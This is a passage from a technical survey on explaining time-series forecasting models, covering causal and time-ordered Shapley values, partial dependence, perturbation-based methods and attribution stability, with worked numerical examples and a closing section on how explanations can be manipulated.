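They also tracked a random forest as it learned from a stream of Australian electricity market data. The electricity price in the state of Victoria was recorded as zero for roughly the first 22,000 observations, and its partial dependence curve was flat. Once real prices appeared, the curve became U-shaped, and later, over a wider range of prices, it became closer to a straight line. An algorithm that detects changes in a stream of numbers determined when to show the user a new plot.

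With $\alpha = 0.001$, as in this example, the latest 693 windows carry half of the total weight. For hourly data, that is about 29 days, so the plot would mostly reflect the current season. If the effect of a lag differs between winter and summer, the curve will drift over the year even when the model stays the same. The theoretical guarantee that iPDP matches ordinary partial dependence for a fixed model assumes that observations are independent and come from an unchanging distribution, which is not true of a seasonal series. To isolate changes in the model, a user can store several versions of it and compute ordinary partial dependence for each on the same windows.

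## Time order and causal influence

SHAP values and partial dependence curves describe how a forecast depends on its inputs, but people who act on forecasts often want to know how their actions would affect the outcome, such as whether demand would change if they raised the price or cancelled a promotion. A model can rely on inputs that don't affect the outcome and make little use of inputs that do.

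### What a model uses, what predicts and what causes

In 1969, Clive Granger proposed what is now economists' standard test of whether one series helps to predict another. A series X Granger-causes a series Y if adding X's past improves forecasts of Y. Versions of the test differ in which data the forecasts use before X is added. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) starts with Y's own past, while *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021) also includes the past of every other measured series.

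The Granger test can pick out a series that has no effect on the outcome. Suppose a supermarket sells more barbecue charcoal when hot weather is coming, and hot weather raises the next day's electricity demand because people turn on their air conditioning. All quantities are measured from their means, and the next day's heat varies independently from day to day with variance 1. Charcoal sales and the next day's demand each equal that heat plus separate noise with variance 1. The best forecast from charcoal alone is 0.5 × sales, which lowers the error variance from 2 to 1.5, so charcoal sales Granger-cause electricity demand. On a day with sales of 2, they receive an attribution of 1, even though demand would stay the same if the shop ran out of charcoal.

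Charcoal sales get this credit because they are a proxy for the weather. If the weather forecast were also an input to the model, the best coefficient for charcoal sales would be 0, and they would no longer Granger-cause demand.

A lag can also be a proxy for an omitted variable. If demand simply follows a slowly changing temperature, a model without temperature might forecast 0.9 × the latest demand. If the grid operator then pays factories to close for a day, lowering demand by one unit, the model's next forecast falls by 0.9, even though demand returns to normal when the factories reopen.

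The table gives four cases in which using, predicting and causing come apart.

| Input | Does the model use it? | Does it help to predict? | Would changing it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charcoal sales, in a model without the weather | Yes | Yes | No |
| A column of noise with a coefficient of 0.2 | Yes | No | No |
| The previous value, in the forecaster 0.9 × latest value | No | Yes | Yes |
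| Boiler output, in a house that a thermostat keeps at exactly 20 degrees | No | No | Yes |

The answer for the previous value depends on the assumption that earlier values of the two-lag series cause later ones. A variable can also have a causal influence without helping to predict the outcome. In a house kept at a constant temperature, boiler output does not help to predict the indoor temperature, but switching the boiler off would cool the house.

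Marginal Shapley values show which inputs the model uses, and conditional ones also reflect which inputs help predict the outcome. Neither shows what would change the outcome. Shin and colleagues warn that the SHAP values for their emissions models indicate only associations, and they call the patterns suggestive. A small value is also no evidence against a causal influence because, as *You Mostly Walk Alone* points out, the model may not have learned to use that input.

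*Forecasting Is Not Attribution* (2026), which concerns models of how advertising affects sales, lists the conditions for interpreting such a model causally. Causes must come before their effects, the inputs must vary enough, the data must include the common causes, and responses must remain stable. Restricting a model to past inputs satisfies only the first condition.

### Revealing the inputs in time order

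Time order does rule out some explanations, since today's demand cannot have caused yesterday's. Ordinary Shapley values ignore this and average over every order in which the inputs could enter. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, let the user decide how much each order counts:

$$\phi_j^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(B_\pi(j)\cup\{j\})-v(B_\pi(j))\bigr]$$

Here $\pi$ is an order of entry, $B_\pi(j)$ is the set of players that enter before $j$, and the weights $w(\pi)$ add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. With any other weights, the resulting value still satisfies efficiency, additivity and the dummy rule, but not symmetry.

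Frye and colleagues deliberately dropped the symmetry requirement. If one input completely determines another, the two carry the same information, so under symmetry they get equal credit. Someone who knows which input is the cause may want to give it all the credit. The formula does this if it gives weight only to orderings that put the cause first. Putting effects first instead shows what a cause adds once its effects are known.

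The user does not need to know the whole causal structure. For a model that predicts income from census data, Frye and colleagues required only that age, sex, native country and race enter before the other eight inputs. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict later inputs such as occupation and working hours.

In the two-lag example, where the latest value is 1 and the previous value is 2, the conditional attributions of 0.214 to the latest value and 0.986 to the previous one are averages over both orders of revealing the values. Revealing them in time order attributes 1.629 to the previous value and −0.429 to the latest. The reverse order attributes 0.343 to the previous value and 0.857 to the latest.

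Ordering the values from oldest to newest shows how the forecast would have changed as data arrived. The −0.429 is the drop in the forecast when the latest value turned out to be 1 instead of the expected 1.714. Ordering them from newest to oldest is more useful for deciding how much history to keep, because it shows what each older value adds to the newer ones.

The choice of order matters just as much when the payoff is the reduction in error variance. With the oldest value first, the previous value receives 0.663 of the total reduction of 0.759, or 87%. With the newest first, it receives 0.024, or 3%. Both shares are valid, but either is almost meaningless without the order.

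With mean replacement, the order makes no difference here, and both lags still receive 0.6.

Using a single order also saves computation. For a window of 24 hours with each hour as a player, one order needs 25 payoffs, compared with about 17 million for all coalitions. If the causal knowledge allows many orders, the user can sample from them. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026), in *Beyond Shapley*, give methods for sampling orders and prove that exact asymmetric values are sometimes quick to compute even when exact ordinary Shapley values are not. They sometimes take the causal order from a Bayesian network, a graph of statistical dependencies, but warn that its arrows need not represent causes.

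### Time order in brain recordings

Frye and colleagues tested time-ordered attributions on recordings of electrical brain activity (EEG). Each one-second recording had 178 time steps and a label for whether the patient was having a seizure. They trained a recurrent network to classify the recordings, then computed how much of its accuracy each step accounted for. With the steps ordered from oldest to newest, the amount per step fell about a hundredfold after 25 steps. Ordinary Shapley values varied less than tenfold over the whole recording.

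The drop shows how quickly further steps become redundant. The ordinary values do not show this because they are spread evenly. The drop does not mean that the first 25 steps are special. Most seizures last 30 to 120 seconds, so each recording is an arbitrary second from inside or outside a seizure, and no part of it should be more informative than another. Revealing the newest step first would presumably concentrate the credit in the last steps instead.

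Frye and colleagues checked this by training a separate classifier for each time step, using only the data up to that step. The classifiers' accuracy closely followed the running total of the time-ordered credit, so a user could estimate from one trained model how well a model with a shorter input would do. This estimate relies on conditional imputation, because mean replacement fills in the later steps without using the early ones. The experiment also concerned classification, whereas a forecasting model's inputs are less interchangeable because the newest values usually carry the most information.

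### Chronological order in SageMaker Clarify

Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a tool for explaining machine learning models, can compute time-ordered attributions for forecasts. According to the AWS documentation page *Asymmetric Shapley Values*, the tool hides parts of the input by setting them to a baseline value. It can then restore the time steps in chronological order, reverse chronological order or both.

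Because the tool uses a baseline value, the choice of order makes no difference for a linear forecaster, but for other models its effect depends on how the inputs combine. Suppose a model adds 6 units only when both lags are high. Chronological order gives all 6 to the latest value, as does the time-consistent method of Villani and colleagues, while anti-chronological order gives all 6 to the one before it. If the model instead adds 6 units when at least one lag is high, the results are reversed.

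AWS suggests that anti-chronological order may suit cases where recent data dominate, such as stock prices. In these examples, it gives more credit to the latest value only when that value can replace the older one. When the model needs both, it credits the older value, so an anti-chronological result cannot be read as evidence about recency without a comparison with the chronological one.

Clarify offers two levels of detail. The coarser level takes less computation and gives each input time step a single attribution for each horizon step, combining the target with its covariates. The finer level separates the target, each covariate and each static input, but it works only in chronological order.

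Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. AWS's *Clarify availability change* states that existing customers can keep using it, but Amazon plans no new features. The page recommends the open-source SHAP library for attributions and offers no replacement for the time-ordered method. The *shapr* package described by Jullum and colleagues computes asymmetric values from an order the user supplies and uses conditional imputation instead of a fixed baseline.

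### Imputing by intervention

Putting the oldest value first does not make conditional attributions causal. In the two-lag example, part of the 1.629 credited to the previous value is really the effect of values before the window. A previous value of 2 suggests that the value before it was also high, and that older value raises the latest one directly.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, remove this credit by changing the imputation. They define the payoff as

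$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

The *do* notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means setting the inputs in $S$ to their values, as an experimenter would, instead of observing them at those values. Withheld inputs then change only if the inputs in $S$ cause them to.

Suppose someone had set the previous value to 2, for example by paying customers to use more electricity that day. This would not affect the value before it, whose mean stays at 0. The expected latest value is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.2, not 1.714. Setting the latest value to 1 would not affect the previous value, whose mean also stays at 0.

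| Lags set | Latest value used | Previous value used | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latest only | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Previous only | 1.2 | 2 | 1.32 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

The previous value adds 1.32 if it enters first and 0.6 if it enters second, an average of 0.96. The latest value adds 0.6 if it enters first and −0.12 if it enters second, an average of 0.24. The next table compares these results with the other calculations for the same forecast. Each pair lists the latest value's attribution first.

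| Imputation | All orders | Oldest first | Newest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean replacement | 0.600, 0.600 | 0.600, 0.600 | 0.600, 0.600 |
| Conditional | 0.214, 0.986 | −0.429, 1.629 | 0.857, 0.343 |
| By intervention | 0.240, 0.960 | −0.120, 1.320 | 0.600, 0.600 |

Heskes and colleagues also divide each attribution into a direct effect and an indirect effect that runs through other inputs. The previous value's direct effect is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 in either order. Its indirect effect is 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 when it enters before the latest value and 0 when it enters after. The indirect effect therefore averages 0.36, and the previous value's total attribution is 0.96. The latest value's attribution is entirely direct.

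They argue that such values are closer to how people explain events, which is by comparing what happened with what would have been normal. For example, a model that predicts bicycle rentals might be applied to two days at 13 degrees, one in autumn and one in winter. Marginal values give the same explanation for both predictions, although 13 degrees is unusually warm for winter.

Heskes and colleagues prefer intervention to asymmetric orders for most purposes. One of their objections is that assuming a causal link can change asymmetric values even if the link has no strength. Their example is a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input receives 1/4. Declaring that the first input precedes the second changes the attributions to 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second, though the data are the same. But they note that people tend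 to credit the root cause of events that unfold in time, which favours combining intervention with the oldest-first order.

The user supplies the causal assumptions, and the data may not show whether they are correct. The calculation above assumed that each value of the series helps produce the next ones. Suppose instead that the series mirrors an unobserved variable, such as temperature, that follows the same two-lag rule. The observations and the best forecaster would be the same, but setting the previous value would no longer affect the latest one, so both lags would receive 0.6.

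In *shapr*, the user lists groups of inputs in causal order and states whether an unseen common cause affects the inputs within each group. The user cannot specify a common cause of inputs in different groups, such as the history before the window. If each lag is its own group, Jullum and colleagues' formula estimates the latest value as 1.714 after a previous value of 2. The attributions are 0.086 for the latest value and 1.114 for the previous one, the same as with imputation forward in time. In a longer window of the two-lag series, the error would affect only the second-oldest lag, because every later lag has both of its causes inside the window.

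### Causes of the forecast and causes of the outcome

Before causal Shapley values appeared, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that marginal Shapley values already answer a causal question. They distinguish real-world features from the numbers entered into a program. A forecasting model is a program, and changing one of its inputs leaves the others unchanged. To find the effect of the changed inputs on the output, they therefore draw the other inputs from their joint distribution without conditioning on the changed ones. This requires only the causal knowledge that a program's inputs cause its output.

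They therefore reject conditional imputation, which can credit an input that the program ignores, as it did with the forecaster 0.9 × latest value.

Heskes and colleagues accept that marginal values are valid for the program but object that these values leave out indirect effects. For the same forecaster, with a latest value of 1 and a previous value of 2, marginal values give 0.9 and 0, while causal Shapley values give 0.36 and 0.54. All of the previous value's credit is indirect. Marginal values are still better for tracing faulty inputs. Causal Shapley values describe the model together with the process that supplies its inputs, and they help explain why the forecast is above average.

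Both calculations explain the forecast rather than the outcome. Charcoal sales of 2 receive a causal Shapley value of 1 because setting them to 2 raises the forecast by 1. Do-Shapley values, the subject of *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025), measure how interventions affect the outcome, and would be 0 for charcoal. Calculating them requires enough causal knowledge to work out how the outcome would respond, which a forecasting model alone cannot provide.

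Other methods assign attributions to the links between variables, drawn as arrows in a causal graph. *Understanding the European energy crisis through structural causal models* (2025) uses one such method, Shapley Flow, to explain XGBoost models. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) also assigns attributions to arrows, and reveals them only in causal order. Splitting the two-lag forecast by route gives 0.6 for the previous value's direct effect, 0.72 for its effect through the latest value, and −0.12 because the latest value was 1 instead of the expected 1.2. There are many ways to combine these parts into a single number per lag, so the same forecast can have many different attributions.

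### Colliders and negative credit

Common causes are not the only source of misleading credit. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, consider a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise blood glucose:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes is coded as 1 or 0, and 15% of patients have it. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 and is unrelated to diabetes. The noise has a standard deviation of 10.

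Suppose the glucose reading is 135. The equation implies a 66% chance of diabetes if the patient ate 60 units of carbohydrate, but only 0.3% if the patient ate 100 units, because the larger breakfast explains the reading. Carbohydrates therefore receive negative Shapley values when intake is high, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes. This happens because glucose is a collider, a variable with two causes, and once its value is known, its causes become correlated even if they were independent before.

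Martin and Haufe's solution treats the input receiving credit as observed and the inputs already present as set by intervention:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j)=E\bigl[Y\mid X_j,\,do(S)\bigr]-E\bigl[Y\mid do(S)\bigr]$$

Setting glucose to 135 reveals nothing about its causes, so carbohydrates receive 0 credit whether they enter before or after glucose. Knowing what someone ate for breakfast still helps to interpret an observed glucose reading, but this benefit is now credited to glucose. According to Martin and Haufe, the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues still wrongly give carbohydrates negative credit in this example. Do-Shapley values give neither input credit because neither causes diabetes, so these values are of little use for diagnosis.

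The paper used only static data, but the same problem can arise in forecasting. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 units a day, and today's promotion adds 10 without affecting tomorrow. A good model subtracts 10 from today's sales if there was a promotion, so it forecasts 110 − 10 = 100 for tomorrow. Relative to an ordinary day, the SHAP values are +10 for today's sales and −10 for the promotion. The model uses the promotion only to work out the underlying level of demand, because today's sales are a collider, affected by both that level and the promotion. A manager might misread the −10 as a sign that promotions bring purchases forward from the next day.

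Causal Shapley values halve the error. If the promotion enters first, it raises today's expected sales to 110 and the forecast stays at 100, so it contributes 0. If it enters after today's sales, it lowers the forecast by 10. The average is −5. Counting only the order in which the cause enters first gives the promotion 0, which is its true effect on tomorrow's sales. This requires knowing that the promotion raised today's sales. Martin and Haufe's method likewise requires the causal graph, which users of real data rarely have.

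### When partial dependence has a causal reading

Partial dependence can estimate a causal effect under a condition identified by the statisticians Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie, which *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) restates. The model's other inputs must satisfy Pearl's back-door criterion. They must block every path that connects the chosen input to the outcome through a common cause, and they must not include anything that the chosen input affects. The formula for the effect of setting an input is then

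$$E\bigl[Y\mid do(X_j=a)\bigr]=E_{X_{-j}}\bigl[E[Y\mid X_j=a,\,X_{-j}]\bigr]$$

Replacing the inner expectation with the model's forecast gives partial dependence. The model must therefore also be accurate for the combinations of inputs the calculation creates, including unusual ones.

If values of the two-lag series cause later values, the latest value meets the condition. Everything that affects both it and the next value acts through the value before the latest one, which is also an input. The latest value's slope of 0.6 is therefore how much the next value would rise if someone raised the latest value by one unit.

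The previous value does not meet the condition because it affects the latest value, which the calculation holds fixed. Its slope of 0.3 therefore fell short of the full effect of 0.66 in the comparison with impulse responses. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves more generally that partial dependence plots show direct effects on a model's output. It proposes separate plots for total effects, which require an explicit causal model of how the inputs affect one another.

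A simpler way to get the full effect of a lag is to train a forecaster that stops at the value of interest and predicts two steps ahead. For the two-lag series, this forecaster is 0.66 × latest value + 0.18 × the value before it. The partial dependence slope for the latest value is 0.66, which is the full effect because the inputs include no later values.

Unseen common causes are harder to deal with. Suppose a hotel raises its price when it notices strong interest from guests, but the forecasting model has no data on that interest. Let all variables be measured from their means, and let interest have variance 1, price equal interest plus independent noise with variance 1, and rooms sold equal 2 × interest − 0.5 × price. The best forecast from the price alone is 0.5 × price, so the partial dependence curve slopes upwards, even though raising the price by one unit would reduce sales by 0.5.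 If the model also received the guests' interest, the slope for price would be the correct −0.5, but checking the accuracy of the original forecasts would not have revealed the missing input.

### Tests against known causal links

To test whether attributions recover causal links, researchers need data with known links, so they usually simulate it. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* compares three models of a series with two lags, where the older value influences the newer one. It counts an attribution to the older value as correct only if that value directly influences the forecast for inputs that can occur.

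| Method | Model uses only the newer value (correct: 0) | Model uses both (correct: above 0) | Model adds a term that is always 0 in real data (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

The paper concludes that marginal methods confuse direct influences with those that pass through other lags. ShapTime, an adaptation of SHAP that treats stretches of time as players, does so here. But Kernel SHAP and TimeSHAP correctly gave the older value no credit when the model used only the newer one. They credited the older value, and so "failed", only when the model had an extra term that used the difference between the newer value and the value implied by the older one. That difference was always 0 in the simulated series for that test. The model does use the older value in that term, so Janzing and colleagues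 would regard the credit as correct.

Tunyi (2026) reports a larger test in *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations*. His method, KARMA, divides each variable into two or three ranges and estimates the probability that the forecast falls in each range, given the recent history. It then averages over the possible values of one lag and measures how much these probabilities shift. If the shift exceeds a threshold, KARMA records a link from that lag to the forecast variable.

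Tunyi simulated five vector autoregressions, whose coefficients give the true links. Precision is the share of links recorded by the method that are real, and recall is the share of real links that it recorded. The last two columns compare each method's ranking of the inputs with the ranking by true coefficients, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Variables | Longest lag | True links | KARMA precision | KARMA recall | KARMA ranking | TimeSHAP ranking |
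|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

KARMA recorded three false links in the third system and missed four real ones in the largest. Its rankings were better than TimeSHAP's in the three larger systems, although another method, WinIT, scored within 0.01 of KARMA in the largest.

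These results are weaker evidence about causal discovery than they seem. Tunyi applied every method to the simulated equations themselves, not to trained forecasters, so a method that correctly identified what the equations used would also identify the true links. In practice, a trained model may rely on the wrong lag, which was possible in Pizarroso Gonzalo's benchmark because it used trained models. Tunyi's simulated systems also had no unobserved causes, so no input could be credited as a proxy for one.

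The comparison is also weak evidence against Shapley values in general. For a linear model with mean replacement, the mean absolute values of exact Shapley values rank the inputs by coefficient size if the series vary by similar amounts. Tunyi left out integrated gradients for a similar reason, since it reproduces a linear model's coefficients exactly. TimeSHAP's lower scores may therefore come from its approximations, or from how the test combined the attributions for several forecast variables.

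*CausalTime* (2023) could make such tests more realistic. It trains neural forecasters on real series and uses SHAP to build a graph of which variables contribute most to each forecast. The paper states that this graph is not the causal graph of the real data, but uses it to generate similar series whose causal links are known. Researchers could train a forecaster on the generated series with one variable hidden, then measure how much credit its proxies receive.

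## Attributions when inputs are perturbed

Sensors fail, readings go missing and data arrive late, so a forecaster's inputs are often wrong or incomplete. Users of attributions may want to know how far the forecast would move if an input changed, and whether the attributions would move too. Researchers also perturb inputs to test a ranking, by deleting the inputs that an attribution method ranks highest and measuring how much worse the forecasts become. An attribution method can do well on one of these three measures and badly on the others.

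### Attribution and sensitivity

Suppose the latest value in the two-lag example is 0, which is also its mean, and the previous value is 2. The forecast is 0.6. With mean replacement, the latest value's attribution is 0.6 × (0 − 0) = 0, but only because the observed value equals its replacement. If a faulty sensor reported the latest value as 1, the forecast would double to 1.2.

The local sensitivity of a forecast to an input is the slope $\partial f/\partial x_j$, the change in the forecast per unit of a small change in the input. In this forecaster, the sensitivity to the latest value is always 0.6. With conditional imputation, an input's attribution and sensitivity can have opposite signs. When the latest value is 0 and the previous value is 2, the latest value's attribution is −0.514 because 0 is lower than expected after a 2, but raising the latest value still raises the forecast.

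Attributions for nonlinear models can mislead in the same way even without conditional imputation. In the model that adds one unit of demand for every degree above or below 15, a temperature of 5 degrees receives an attribution of +10 if the replacement value is 15 degrees. One more degree would lower the forecast by one unit, but a user might conclude from the positive attribution that warmer weather would raise it.

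In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that someone who sees only a model's attributions has no guarantee of beating a random guess about whether a small change in an input will raise or lower the output. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy efficiency and treat the parts of an additive model separately, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Efficiency requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the forecast and a baseline, which may lie far from the current input. A flexible model can match both values and still have any slope at the current input, so two models with identical attributions can react to a small change in opposite ways.

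This is a worst case, and attributions may be more reliable for a trained forecaster. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found poor average performance in tests on eight standard tabular and image datasets. They cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers made this mistake, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's result. They recommend changing the input and rerunning the model instead. For a single window, this produces one of the individual curves that are averaged in a partial dependence plot.

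### Changing the inputs directly

Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou (2025), in *PAX-TS*, build an explanation method for forecasters on direct changes. To perturb time step $t$, the method changes the value there by a fraction $\alpha$ and the values around it by less:

$$x'_i=x_i\,(1+\alpha\,p_i\,a_i),\qquad p_i=\exp\Bigl[-s\Bigl(\frac{i-t}{w}\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The weight $p_i$ falls with distance from $t$ and is 0 beyond $w$ steps. The weight $a_i$ is the smaller of $x_i$ and $x_t$ divided by the larger, so values unlike $x_t$ change less. This smoothing makes the altered window more plausible than one with a single displaced point. The method measures the change in a property of the forecast, such as its maximum or its value at one horizon step, and divides that change by the distance between the original and altered windows. It averages these ratios over several values of $\alpha$, reversing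 the sign when $\alpha$ is negative.

In the two-lag example with a latest value of 1 and a previous value of 2, raising the latest value by 10% also raises the previous one by 0.078 with the paper's settings ($w=2$, $s=1$). The forecast rises by 0.083. Dividing this rise by 0.127, the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed windows, gives a ratio of 0.66. Changing the latest value alone would have given 0.6, so the smoothing mixes some of the previous value's effect into the ratio. The formula assumes a positive series. A latest value of 0 would not change, so with standardised data the user has to perturb the values in their original units or add a fixed amount.

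Kreuzer and colleagues tested six models and a naive forecast on ten datasets, with 20 input steps and 20 horizon steps. They sorted the resulting grids of input steps against horizon steps into six visual patterns and compared the models' errors with those of the naive forecast.

| Pattern in the grid | Cases | Error relative to naive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regions of positive and negative response | 5 | 0.29 |
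| Diagonals across the whole window | 12 | 0.42 |
| Diagonals over the last season only | 6 | 0.46 |
| Other | 5 | 0.71 |
| Response to the last step only | 24 | 0.96 |
| Nearly all responses of one sign | 8 | 0.97 |

Diagonals indicate a seasonal model. On monthly rainfall data, the most accurate model responded to values 12 months before each forecast step, while a much less accurate one responded mainly to the last value.

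These patterns are weaker evidence about what makes a model accurate than they appear in the table. If the naive forecast repeats the last value, a model that responds only to that value will tend to have a similar error. Seasonal data also tend to produce both diagonals and large improvements over the naive forecast, so part of the difference may come from the datasets.

With six values of $\alpha$, the full grid takes 120 altered forecasts and one unaltered forecast. In early experiments, the ratios hardly depended on the size of $\alpha$, which suggests that the models responded almost linearly to changes of up to 10%. Larger faults need a separate test. The ratios do not add up to the forecast. The method also perturbs only one place at a time, so it can miss effects that appear only when two distant inputs change together.

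### Outliers, missing readings and late data

The effect of a real fault depends on what the forecaster receives in place of the correct value. The table shows several faults in the two-lag example, where the three most recent values are 2.5, 2 and 1, from oldest to latest.

| Fault | Latest value used | Previous value used | Forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | – |
| Latest reading 1 too high | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | +0.6 |
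| Latest reading missing, mean used | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Latest reading missing, previous one repeated | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | +0.6 |
| Latest reading missing, estimated from previous one | 1.714 | 2 | 1.629 | +0.429 |
| All data one step late | 2 | 2.5 | 1.95 | +0.75 |

Replacing the latest value with the mean gives it an attribution of 0.6. This correctly predicts the effect of losing that reading only if the software also fills the gap with the mean. Many systems repeat the last available reading instead, which moves the forecast in the opposite direction.

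Even when the imputation matches the software's rule, a Shapley value can misstate the effect of losing an input. With conditional imputation, the latest value's attribution is +0.214, which suggests that the forecast would fall without it, but the forecast rises by 0.429. The two differ because the Shapley value also averages in the latest value's contribution when the previous value is missing. The effect of losing a single input is measured by $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{j\})$, the forecast with all inputs minus the forecast with only input $j$ missing. A forecaster that can run on subsets of its inputs, such as the one in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, can provide this number without a rule for filling in missing values.

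Late data shift every lag at once, so no single attribution describes the result. If the user knows about the delay, it is better to forecast two steps ahead from the data that have arrived. In the table's example, this gives 0.66 × 2 + 0.18 × 2.5 = 1.77.

The local slope can be a poor guide to the effect of a large outlier. A faulty reading of 100 adds about 60 to the two-lag forecast and about 30 to the next one, when the reading has moved to the second lag. A decision tree's forecast stops changing once the reading passes the tree's highest split. Attributions can help to find the fault afterwards, because a reading of 100 receives an attribution of 60.

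Models that are equally accurate on clean data can lose different amounts of accuracy when their inputs are faulty. The swapped forecaster (0.3 × latest value + 0.6 × previous value) and the one-lag forecaster (0.9 × latest value) both have an error variance of 0.267 on clean data. If each reading contains an independent sensor error with variance 0.1, the error variance rises by 0.1 × (0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.045 for the swapped forecaster and by 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081 for the one-lag forecaster. The swapped forecaster's increase is smaller because it spreads its weight over two readings, whose errors partly average out.

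Widener, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2025), in *On Identifying Why and When Foundation Models Perform Well on Time-Series Forecasting*, note that SHAP and partial dependence, even when adapted to time series, often give limited information about how robust a model is to perturbed inputs. They add ratings of how much a model's errors vary between series and between months or weekdays. Gradient boosting had the lowest scaled error on all four of their datasets, but on the three they rated, its errors varied with the month or weekday at least as much as any other model's. The ratings reveal unreliable periods that SHAP does not show, but they compare errors on recorded data and do not alter the inputs either.

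### Whether attributions stay steady

To measure the stability of an attribution method, a user can make small changes to a window and find the largest resulting change in the attributions $\phi$ relative to the change in the inputs:

$$L(x)=\max_{0<\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\frac{\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert x'-x\rVert}$$

Here $r$ is the largest change considered, and a lower $L$ means steadier attributions. In the two-lag example, $L$ is 0.6 with mean replacement and 0.86 with conditional imputation.

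A lower score is not always better. A method that gave every input the same attribution in every window would get the best possible score, 0, but be useless. A high score can also come from the model rather than the explanation. Suppose a tree forecasts 1 if the latest value is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. When that value rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its attribution jumps by 1, a ratio of 50, but so does the forecast. Comparing the change in the attributions with the change in the forecast distinguishes an unstable explanation from an unstable model. *NVExplain* describes stability and faithfulness (how well attributions reflect what drives the forecasts) as complementary. Of its test datasets, the electrical transformer data ETTh1 had by far the highest sensitivity to perturbation but also the highest faithfulness.

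The result also depends on how the inputs are perturbed. *Explainability in action*, a comparison on tabular health data, adds small Gaussian noise to each case. SHAP explanations of a random forest generally changed less than those from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for random variations of the input. The paper warns that the added noise does not represent realistic changes in a patient. In a forecasting model, independent noise in each lag would represent random reading errors but not a sensor's gradual drift.

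In *Validating Explainer Methods*, Haag, Hopf and Staake (2026) tested explanations of electricity demand estimates for 1,262 Irish households. Their models estimate yearly electricity use per square metre from 14 household characteristics, such as floor area and the number of adults. The models use no lagged values, although the paper calls the task numerical forecasting. They compared SHAP and LIME, both applied to XGBoost, with linear regression and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input.

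They measured three properties:

- For consistency, they divided the households into five groups with similar distributions of electricity use. A characteristic counted as consistent if the spread of its attributions did not differ significantly between the groups.
- For stability, they clustered similar households and checked how often the same characteristic ranked highest across clusters. A score of 1 means that it was the same in every cluster. They averaged the score over 2 to 50 clusters.
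- For faithfulness, they replaced the input with the largest positive attribution by its mean and recorded the change in the prediction, then did the same for the most negative one.

| Method | Consistent characteristics | Stability | Change after replacing most positive input | Change after replacing most negative input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP with XGBoost | 14 of 14 | 0.697 | −7.3 | +6.4 |
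| LIME with XGBoost | 12 of 14 | 0.634 | −6.9 | +5.5 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 13 of 14 | 0.716 | −7.9 | +5.1 |
| Linear regression | 2 of 14 | 0.660 | −5.3 | +6.2 |

SHAP did better than LIME on every measure, and the comparison is fair because both were applied to the same model. The faithfulness figures for the other two methods come from different models, which may respond more or less strongly to the same change in input.

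The stability score compares clusters of different households, so it does not test whether similar households receive similar explanations. If floor area matters most in large houses and electric heating matters most in small flats, correct explanations would score lower than explanations that always ranked floor area first.

The regression's low consistency is also puzzling. Haag and colleagues suggest that the method is sensitive to outliers. But if the coefficients are fixed, the spread of its attributions can differ between groups only if the spread of the inputs differs, and random groups of about 250 households should rarely differ in spread for 12 of 14 characteristics. Refitting the regression in each group could produce this result, but the score would then partly measure how much the regression changes when refitted.

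### Manipulating an explanation

Explanations can be distorted by deliberate changes as well as small accidental ones. A developer can build a model that behaves differently only on the unrealistic inputs that SHAP creates. For example, if the two-lag forecaster also receives the latest change, $D=L-P$, the developer can rewrite the forecaster as $0.9P+0.6D$. Every real forecast stays the same, but SHAP with mean replacement always gives the latest value $L$ an attribution of 0, and an auditor might conclude that the model ignores it. *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, 2021) describes earlier work in which Slack and colleagues gave biased classifiers harmless-looking SHAP and LIME explanations.

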